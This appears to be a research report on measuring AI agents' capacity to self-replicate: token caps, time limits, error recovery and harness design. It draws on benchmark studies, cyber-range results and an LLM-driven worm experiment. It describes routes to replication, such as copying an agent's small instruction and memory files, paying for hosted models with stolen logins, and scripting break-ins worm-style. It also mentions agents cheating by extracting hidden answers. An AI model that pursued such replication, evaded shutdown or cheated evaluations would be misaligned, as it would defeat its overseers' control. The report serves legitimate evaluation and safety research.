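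An agent may also need to work out each problem only once. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which ordinary code handles routine operations and the model handles anything unexpected. A conventional worm can spread to tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes because it does no reasoning. If an agent spent three days working out how to set up one type of TV box, a script could repeat the steps on identical boxes, and most of the remaining delay would be transfer time. The saving would be smaller on a varied network, where the agent keeps meeting unfamiliar devices.

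An agent saves the most time by not copying the model. Open-source harnesses such as OpenClaw define an individual agent by a few text files that hold its instructions and memory. An agent can copy these files to an ordinary server, install the harness and connect it to a model that a company hosts. The files total around 50 kilobytes, about one two-millionth the size of a 100-gigabyte model, and even the 10-megabit connection would carry them in 0.04 seconds. The new machine needs no graphics processor, and the copy runs as fast as the original.

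Anthropic calls this kind of system an "API-based replicator", TechRadar reports (an API lets one program use another, in this case the hosted model). In Anthropic's scenario, it uses stolen login details to pay for the model. It is a borderline case of self-replication because the copy has the original's goal and memory, but neither has the model's weights. The company that hosts the model could stop every copy it can identify by closing the accounts, which would not stop a copy that had its own weights. A copy that lost its account would have to find another provider or another way to pay, which could again mean waiting for approval.

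An agent can skip those waits if its user has already given it access to a cloud account and a paid model service. Creating a copy might then take only minutes, but a four-hour test would be too short to show whether the copy was still running on the fourth day.

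## How much does success rise when agents get more tokens?

A larger token cap lets an agent think more but does not shorten its waits. AISI, the Fudan researchers and Palisade did not compare the same agents at different token caps, so their replication studies provide little evidence of how much the extra thinking would help. Better evidence comes from other tasks, some of which resemble parts of replication.

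The broadest comparison is the June 2026 AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, although no benchmark included every model. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run.

### How the study gave agents more room

Six of the models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted five of the benchmarks. Each model ran every task ten times. In five runs, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the harness had saved the answer. For the two hacking benchmarks, the study reused results AISI had already collected.

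The agents had three advantages over those in a typical test. Their token caps were 10 to 1,000 times the usual size, they could submit answers repeatedly, and the harness used context compaction, which summarised the older part of the record once the full record passed 130,000 tokens.

Without compaction, an agent could not use much of a very large token cap. If its record grew by 1,000 tokens at each step, it would fill a 200,000-token context window after about 200 steps. By then it would have read about 20 million tokens, leaving 80 million of a 100-million-token cap unused. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high on a set of puzzle games once the harness used compaction and let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

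The seven benchmarks differ widely in how much they have in common with replication.

| Benchmark | Content | Cap, in tokens | Closest part of replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 self-contained hacking problems | 50 million | Breaking into one machine |
| The Last Ones | One attack on a simulated company network, in 32 steps | 100 million | Breaking into several machines in sequence |
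| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 10 million | Installing and starting a copy |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 changes to existing software | 30 million | Repairing software that does not run |
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 10 million | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions, without tools | 5 million | None |
| HealthBench | 100 hard medical conversations, without tools | 10 million | None |

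TerminalBench is probably the closest match to starting a copy, because the agent works on a machine, sees error messages and can try again. None of the seven benchmarks measures whether a copy keeps running for days, and none makes the agent wait for a bank or a cloud provider.

### The success curve and its slope

For each run, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first gave a correct answer. The cumulative success curve is then

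y(t) = number of runs that succeeded within t tokens ÷ number of all runs.

Suppose ten agents have a cap of 10 million tokens each. Four succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 7 million tokens, and six never do. The curve stands at 20% at one million tokens, 30% at five million and 40% at ten million. (On HealthBench and The Last Ones, which give partial credit, the curve shows the average score instead.)

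To judge whether a curve is still rising when the test ends, the researchers compare success at the cap with success at half the cap:

slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from a doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. In the example, the slope is (40 − 30)/0.301, or about 33 percentage points per tenfold increase. The study counts a curve as levelling off if its slope is below one point per tenfold increase, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

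A few runs can therefore determine whether a curve counts as still rising. Each model had 355 runs on the capture-the-flag tasks, and two successes in the second half of the token budget would be enough for its curve to count as rising. On FrontierMath, which has only 12 tasks, one late success would be enough.

The curve counts any success, so it can never fall, even if an agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This matters most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then submitted a worse one. Counting any success makes sense for replication, because a copy that is already running does not stop when the original agent makes a mistake.

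For the lower part of the curve, the researchers took long runs and treated them as if they had ended earlier. An agent that knew from the start it had only a million tokens might skip some checks and finish sooner. The curve may therefore understate success in tests that actually impose a small cap, and so exaggerate the gain from a larger one.

### Where more tokens help

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much success on each benchmark rose between the largest budget in typical published tests and their own cap. The budgets differ so much that the raw gains are hard to compare, so the last column of the table gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

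| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because the token budget rose by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in tokens, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The paper nevertheless groups it with SWE-Bench Pro as a benchmark with little left to gain. Of the five benchmarks in the table, TerminalBench has the tasks closest to self-replication.

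On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely changed when the token budget rose more than 600-fold, perhaps because an agent that lacks a piece of medical knowledge can't work it out by thinking for longer.

The paper's FrontierMath figure is uncertain, at 11.7 ± 11.0 points averaged over six models and only 12 problems. Only about 5% of the FrontierMath runs reached the token cap, and most unsuccessful runs ended because the agent kept repeating its answer. A higher cap can help only the runs that reach the old one, so under the same rules it could add at most about five points.

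*More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This figure and the table can both be true because they start from different budgets. The table starts at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench, by which point agents had already made nearly all of the improvement. AISI does not specify whether the 25% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Success at the caps was about two in three, so the starting level would be about 53% if the increase is relative and 41% if it is in percentage points.

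The headline figure is the better guide to what an ordinary test misses. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, and McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to tokens by measuring how many their own agents had used when time ran out. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is only 15 minutes, so most tasks stop at far fewer tokens, where extra tokens raise success more.

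### Hacking tasks, and a result that points the other way

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. For about 8% of these tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

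AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, an average of 5.4 points per doubling. Early doublings take few tokens, but at that rate, going from 25 million to 50 million takes another 25 million tokens to add the same 5.4 points.

An earlier exercise found almost no benefit from a larger token cap. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government bodies from several countries, with AISI leading the work on hacking. The testers gave two unnamed models, E and F, two sets of capture-the-flag tasks and capped runs at 2.5 million or 5 million tokens. Doubling the cap had a negligible effect, even though Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, the harder set. The gains had already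 slowed sharply before one million tokens.

The small size of a doubling only partly explains the result. Between one million and five million tokens, a curve as steep as the one in AISI's illustration would rise by about 12 points, but these curves stayed nearly flat. This is probably because the models were weaker. Both succeeded in only about one in ten attempts at Cybench, and AISI's work with Irregular found that older models levelled off early while those released since November 2025 kept improving.

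Unlike Model E, Model F usually gave up long before the cap and ran out of tokens in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs. The exercise has no results for Model F on Cybench at 5 million tokens, so the Cybench finding is based only on Model E.

The share of failed runs that reach a cap is thus a poor measure of how much the cap lowers the success rate. It is an upper bound on the gain from a higher cap, and the actual gain may be close to zero.

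### What newer models do with extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues split progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes before it solves a task. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within the model's reach.

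The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Tokens written per solved task | Reliability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
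| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

The researchers conclude that newer models do better mainly because they can solve more tasks and solve them more reliably. On hacking tasks, newer models also use far fewer tokens. Part of this saving may come from comparing different sets of tasks, but on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest model wrote about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest. If the total token count falls at the same rate, the newest model can do about two and a half times as much work on those tasks under a fixed cap.

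A fixed cap can therefore be high enough for familiar tasks but too low to show a model's best results on harder ones. AISI tracks this with time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. For the strongest models, AISI estimates a horizon on hacking tasks of roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the higher cap.

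The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. A 14-hour horizon is therefore longer than any task in the suite. AISI keeps the lower token cap for comparing models over time because, without it, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

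One of those six long tasks is an unusually clear case of a cap causing failure. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved the other five on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap.

AISI also finds that tasks need more tokens the longer they would take a skilled person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. This relationship is an average with wide variation, and at least one model has finished an eight-hour task with 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than the average suggests. The time replication would take a person is therefore only a rough guide to the token cap it needs.

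Reliability matters most in a chain of copies. If the success rate per step rose from 20% to 60%, the chance of completing three steps without retries would rise from under 1% to 22%. A study that reports only whether a model has ever replicated would not show this difference.

### Being told whether an answer is right

Agents scored higher on every benchmark when they could submit more than one answer, but the benefit of being told whether each answer was right varied. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they raised it by 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

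On TerminalBench, feedback had no clear effect on how many tasks agents eventually solved, but it reduced the number of submissions they needed. Agents made 90% of their gains by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without it. Even without feedback, they could learn a good deal by running commands and reading the results.

A replicating agent gets similar feedback on many of its steps without an evaluator's help. It can check whether a login worked, whether a file is complete, and whether a copied model answers requests. More tokens should help with these steps for the same reason they help on TerminalBench and the hacking tasks. They are likely to help less with persistence, because a copy may run normally until someone removes it. AISI likewise expects smaller gains where feedback is absent, delayed or unreliable.

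### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long run (serial use) or on ten independent runs of one million each (parallel use). Short runs give the agent more fresh starts, but none of them can complete a task that needs more than one million tokens. If replication takes three million, only the long run can succeed.

McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect by dividing each benchmark's full budget equally among ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded.

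| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget from which ten runs do better, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

The benchmarks at the top consist of questions an agent can answer without tools, so a short run is often long enough. On the others, the agent has to build up work on a machine, and splitting the tokens across ten runs helps only near the full budget. Newer models gained less from short runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long run.

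Replication is closer to the second group, because each step depends on the one before. The pass@10 score in RepliBench therefore can't replace a longer test. Ten attempts give an agent ten chances to avoid an early mistake, but if the cap is too low for the task, all ten will fail. A long run also lets the agent keep the access it has gained, which it would lose by starting a new attempt.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

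The evidence closest to end-to-end replication comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, the agent must move between machines on a company's network and extract protected data. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in April 2026. With up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

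If an evaluator counted only complete attacks, the success rate on The Last Ones would be zero up to 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model needed more tokens or couldn't do the task. AISI avoids this problem by counting how many of the 32 steps each agent completes. Replication tests need intermediate measures for the same reason. Palisade's experiment has eight milestones, but the Fudan success rates count only working copies.

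Even with partial credit, a model's score can level off either because the model can't get further or because few steps remain. Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, stopped improving after completing few of the steps, while Mythos Preview levelled off with most of them done. AISI expects recent models in general to improve beyond 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview's results offer little support for that, but the other three models' scores were still rising.

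These networks were small and undefended, and the agent began with some access. AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the range took five months to build and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

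Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and a fault in the test equipment ended its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never solved it, so the results reflect better models as well as long runs.

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget.

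A four-hour limit would have stopped all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, so an evaluator would have reported a success rate of 0% instead of 100%. A one-day limit would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have ended the median GPT-6.2 Astra run after about half an hour, assuming that run's average rate of token use.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Some security features were missing, and the software lacked recent updates. An error in the set-up also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended. With that error fixed, successful runs would probably take longer, and some might fail.

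Zero Energy resembles the break-in stage of replication, and its network is much better protected than the single vulnerable machines Palisade used. But the run ended when the agent gained administrative control of one part of the network. The agent did not have to find a machine with suitable graphics processors, transfer a 100-gigabyte model or start a copy, and nobody tried to remove it afterwards.

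## Do errors pile up in long runs, or do agents recover from them?

Long runs like those on Zero Energy give an agent more time to make progress, but also more chances to make a mistake that ruins the attempt. If agents rarely recover from mistakes, a run of several days is much less likely to succeed than its extra time suggests.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed it to explain results from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests agents on tasks of different lengths. The chance of fatal failure per unit of time, given that the run has survived so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance:

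S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T50 is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a T50 of 12 hours would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks and 1.6% of 72-hour tasks, since 72 hours is six half-lives.

Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, so a 72-hour task is nine eight-hour working days. The agent may finish much sooner, or later if it has to wait for something.

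Ord suggests that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If so, agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Agents that recovered well would succeed on long tasks more often than the formula predicts.

### METR's time horizon

T50 is the same quantity as METR's 50% time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is measured. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The runs have token and time limits, and METR checks afterwards whether the agent had enough tokens.

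METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a T50 of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). For a 72-hour task, the half-life formula gives a success rate of 0.005% if T50 is 5 hours and 47% if it is 66 hours.

The time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR treats cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contains the answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon at 11.3 hours if it counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discards those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The technology news site The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so any prediction for a 72-hour task extrapolates well beyond the data.

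METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. Agents at Google succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent was about 16 minutes after the essay's adjustments. Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on METR tasks of four hours. A real replication attempt would probably be closer to the companies' untidier work, since the agent would have to find out for itself what each machine and provider required.

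### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but the measured gap is wider. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly an elevenfold difference. Given how well agents do on long tasks, they fail on short ones more often than the half-life model predicts.

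Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. That curve, the Weibull, adds one number, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

This is the half-life model when k is 1, but if k is lower, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Ord reports k values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, although a later paper by Zhao gives Hamilton's range for the strongest models as 0.6 to 0.9. The table shows how much k matters for an agent with a T50 of 12 hours.

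| k | 1-hour task | 12-hour task | 72-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life model) | 94% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 86% | 50% | 13% |
| 0.37 (people) | 76% | 50% | 26% |

If the hazard fell within each task, an agent still working after a day would be less likely to fail on the second day than on the first. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. For example, an agent with a half-life of 2 hours on half the tasks and 100 hours on the rest would complete 44% of 20-hour tasks and 38% of 40-hour tasks. Its success rate would drop steeply at first and then level off, although the hazard is constant within every task.

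METR's data contain such a mixture. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of this kind, however precise, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help settle this. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. In the example, two runs both succeed on 38% of 20-hour tasks, and a single run succeeds on 38% of 40-hour tasks. If the single-run success rate falls to the two-run rate only on tasks more than twice as long, the hazard falls within tasks, and if it does so on tasks less than twice as long, the hazard rises.

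This test gave no sign of a falling hazard for any model in METR's runs. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the matching task was clearly less than twice as long, which points to a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. Three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rise, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed and timed.

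The hazard would rise if early errors caused later ones, but it could also rise because a two-day task contains harder problems than two separate one-day tasks. Zhao's test also assumes that runs of the same task fail independently and that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. There is currently no good reason to expect an agent to become more reliable the longer it works.

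### What one retry is worth

An agent that can notice and undo its errors may do far better than its half-life suggests. If we split the 72-hour task into 72 one-hour steps, an agent with a T50 of 12 hours completes each step 2^(−1/12) = 94.4% of the time. Without retries, its chance of completing all 72 is 0.944^72, or 1.6%, as before.

Allowing one retry per step raises the chance of finishing to 80% if the agent notices and undoes every error, because a step then fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.056² = 0.3% of the time. If the agent notices only half of its errors, a step succeeds with probability 0.944 + 0.056 × 0.5 × 0.944 = 0.970, and the chance of finishing is 11%.

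| Share of errors noticed and undone | Chance of finishing all 72 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Half | 11% |
| 90% | 54% |
| All | 80% |

Noticing errors can matter more than avoiding them. If the agent's half-life were six hours, it would make nearly twice as many errors, but it would still finish 42% of the time if it caught them all. To finish 80% of the time without retries, it would need a half-life of about 220 hours. But most of the benefit comes from catching the last few errors. Catching half of all errors helps about as much as halving the error rate.

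Retries add only about four steps to a typical run. But under a cap of exactly 72 steps, the agent couldn't retry at all, and its success rate would fall back to 1.6%. Ten spare steps would be enough for the retries in nearly every run.

This calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time. If half of the step failures came from steps the agent could never do, an agent that detected every error would still succeed only about 12% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the agent can undo its errors. It can retry a failed installation, but it cannot withdraw an alert that a failed login sent to an administrator.

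### Errors in long office tasks

Agents do much worse when a task depends on information that changes or is hard to find. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

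Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Under the half-life model, even the results for the shortest tasks imply a T50 of no more than 22 minutes. METR's T50 estimate for Opus 4.6, an earlier model, is more than 30 times as long.

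A half-life therefore depends on both the agent and the type of task. Length only partly determines how hard a task is, since agents also did badly on 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour. Replication combines command-line work, which resembles METR's tasks, with opening accounts and dealing with providers, which is closer to these office tasks. A T50 estimated from software tasks alone would probably be too optimistic for the whole sequence.

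*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that extra computation mostly raises partial credit rather than completion rates. The clearest evidence is that GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. The comparison between models is less convincing. Opus 4.8 wrote six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored 5 points higher on partial credit, but its completion rate was also higher, by nearly 8 points. Part of each difference must come from the models themselves.

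Less than 7% of the effort of agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* went to recovering from and repairing errors. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors there were. The agent in the retry example catches every error and uses only about 5% of its steps for retries, but the *OSWORLD 2.0* agents failed far more often, so they should have needed more repair. In one task, a chat message changed the rules for approving purchases while the agent was working, and a later message corrected the budget. Agents tended to continue with their earlier decisions. They also sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

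### How recovery changes as the work grows

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of work more systematically. They generated 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, with later activities depending on the results of earlier ones. They measured task size by the number of tokens a scripted solution exchanged with its tools, which ranged from 64,000 to one million. The average share of goals that agents met fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest.

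These results allow a rough check of the half-life model. The largest tasks involve about 16 times as much work as the smallest. If the chance of failure per unit of work were constant, the success rate on the largest tasks would be about the success rate on the smallest raised to the 16th power.

| Model | Success on smallest tasks | Half-life prediction for largest | Actual success on largest |
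|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 19% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 5% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 2% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | Under 0.01% | 1.9% |

All five models did better than predicted, but mixing may again explain this. At the largest size, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen each succeeded on more than half the tasks in two businesses, while every model failed every task in two others.

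Agents recovered from errors less reliably on larger tasks. After failing a check, they met the same goal within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on the smallest tasks and 73.0% on the largest. In the 72-step example, an agent that recovered from 88% of its errors would finish 61% of the time, and one that recovered from 73% would finish 33% of the time.

Errors also became harder to spot. In the simulated social media business, agents sometimes ran a script successfully and submitted its exact output, but a later stage rejected it for breaking a business rule. The rejection rate for such submissions rose from 3.4% to 16.5%. An agent that takes a script's success as proof that the work is right would miss these errors until later. In replication, a similar error might be copying a file, without any error message, to a machine with too little memory to run it.

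Liu and colleagues also measured how much spare tool calls help agents recover from errors. Each agent could make as many calls as the scripted solution, plus one spare call for every two business operations in that solution. Among runs in which something had gone wrong, success on the smallest tasks was 13.6% without the spare calls and 70.8% with them. On the largest tasks, it was 5.3% and 27.4%. A cap that only just covers an error-free run would therefore have hidden most of the agents' ability to recover, as in the retry example.

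### Agents that stop too soon

More budget does not help an agent that stops early. On SkillHorizon's largest tasks, 54% of the failed final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left. On the smallest tasks, the figure was 2.4%.

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* examines what happens when the harness does not let the agent stop. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, attempted 41 security tasks with 16 milestones each and a limit of 2,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model. Under the usual rules, 97% of DeepSeek's runs and 93% of MiMo's ended because the agent stopped voluntarily. The researchers then had the harness ask the agent to continue after each such stop, and compact the context when the record grew too long. DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 milestones, and MiMo's from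 3.02 to 5.39.

Most of the progress came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 milestones in turns 101 to 200, but only 0.04 in turns 501 to 600. By then, 42% of its turns were further attempts to stop, up from 1%. These turns count toward a token cap, so a run can use much of its budget while the agent repeats that it has finished.

The summaries from compaction may have made this worse. In 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's, at least one summary contained the claim that a milestone was impossible. After such a summary, DeepSeek worked for an average of 66 turns before trying to stop again, compared with 116 turns after other summaries. For MiMo, the averages were 81 and 109.

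Some of these judgements were wrong, because the agents later reached 11% (DeepSeek) and 14% (MiMo) of the milestones they had called impossible. Runs without such a judgement reached the same milestones about twice as often, but that comparison is unfair because it counts successes from the whole of those runs and only successes after the judgement in the others. Difficult tasks would also lead to more pessimistic summaries and fewer milestones.

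The researchers tested a remedy in which the harness restarted the agent from a summary whenever at least 4 of its last 20 responses were attempts to stop. The summary had to list any claims that something was impossible as unproven. On the 21 tasks that a stronger model had fully solved, DeepSeek averaged 6.65 milestones with this remedy, up from 5.95 with ordinary summaries, and MiMo averaged 7.62, up from 6.38. DeepSeek's runs also cost 16% less.

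The fresh starts appear to matter more than the wording. When only the wording changed, DeepSeek averaged 5.32 milestones, fewer than with ordinary summaries. The evidence that pessimistic summaries limit agents' progress is therefore weaker than the evidence that agents stop too soon.

### Having a second agent check the work

If agents miss their own errors, a separate check may catch more of them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles, which the same model can fill. A manager chooses the next piece of work, an executor does it, starting with an empty record, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. The harness counts a piece of work as done only if the auditor finds evidence for it on the machine, whatever the executor reports.

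With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.2%. On WeaveBench, which combines command-line and desktop work, success rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. Completion on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine, but that comparison is less exact because the lower figure comes from the benchmark's own tests, which used a different agent set-up.

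The gains cannot all come from the auditor, because the harness also gives the executor a fresh record for each piece of work. Palisade Research's Qwen runs also gave the second agent a fresh record, but they had no independent check of the first agent's work. Such a check might have helped the runs that stalled at the handover. Managing and auditing also use tokens, which leaves fewer for the task itself under a fixed cap.

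### A short budget or a wasted one

A run that reaches its cap may have had too little budget or wasted it, and the final score does not show which. Sonthalia and colleagues gave every agent the same budget, and one task was to extract details from product listings. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored around 0.44 out of 1 when they answered one listing at a time. The cheap systems they built to process millions of listings scored 0.405 for Terra and 0.154 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's lower score reflects how it used the budget more than how well it knew the task.

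The record of a run shows more clearly than its score whether the agent was stuck or needed more time. An agent that passed a new milestone ten minutes before the cap probably needed more time, unlike one that had been repeating a failed command for hours. A long gap between milestones doesn't prove that an agent was stuck, because it may have been waiting for a 100-gigabyte file. The evaluator would have to check whether the agent was using tokens during the gap, and what for.

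An agent that keeps repeating a failed command may still be able to do the task. The evaluator could restart it from a summary, with its files intact and its failed attempts marked as unproven, and see whether it makes progress. An agent that stopped by itself at hour two also needs to be restarted this way, because raising the cap from four hours to four days would not change its result.

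## What have runs lasting days shown?

Restarting an agent on its second day helps only if the agent can still make progress by then. The closest direct evidence on replication comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), which ran a computer worm driven by a language model on a test network of 33 machines for seven days, 15 separate times. In an average run, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4.

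This worm used a language model to examine each machine and work out how to get in, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and can be stopped by patching the flaws they rely on. The model dates from 2025, has published weights and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The researchers did not train it further, but they built an elaborate harness to make up for its weaknesses.

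### Seven days on a test network

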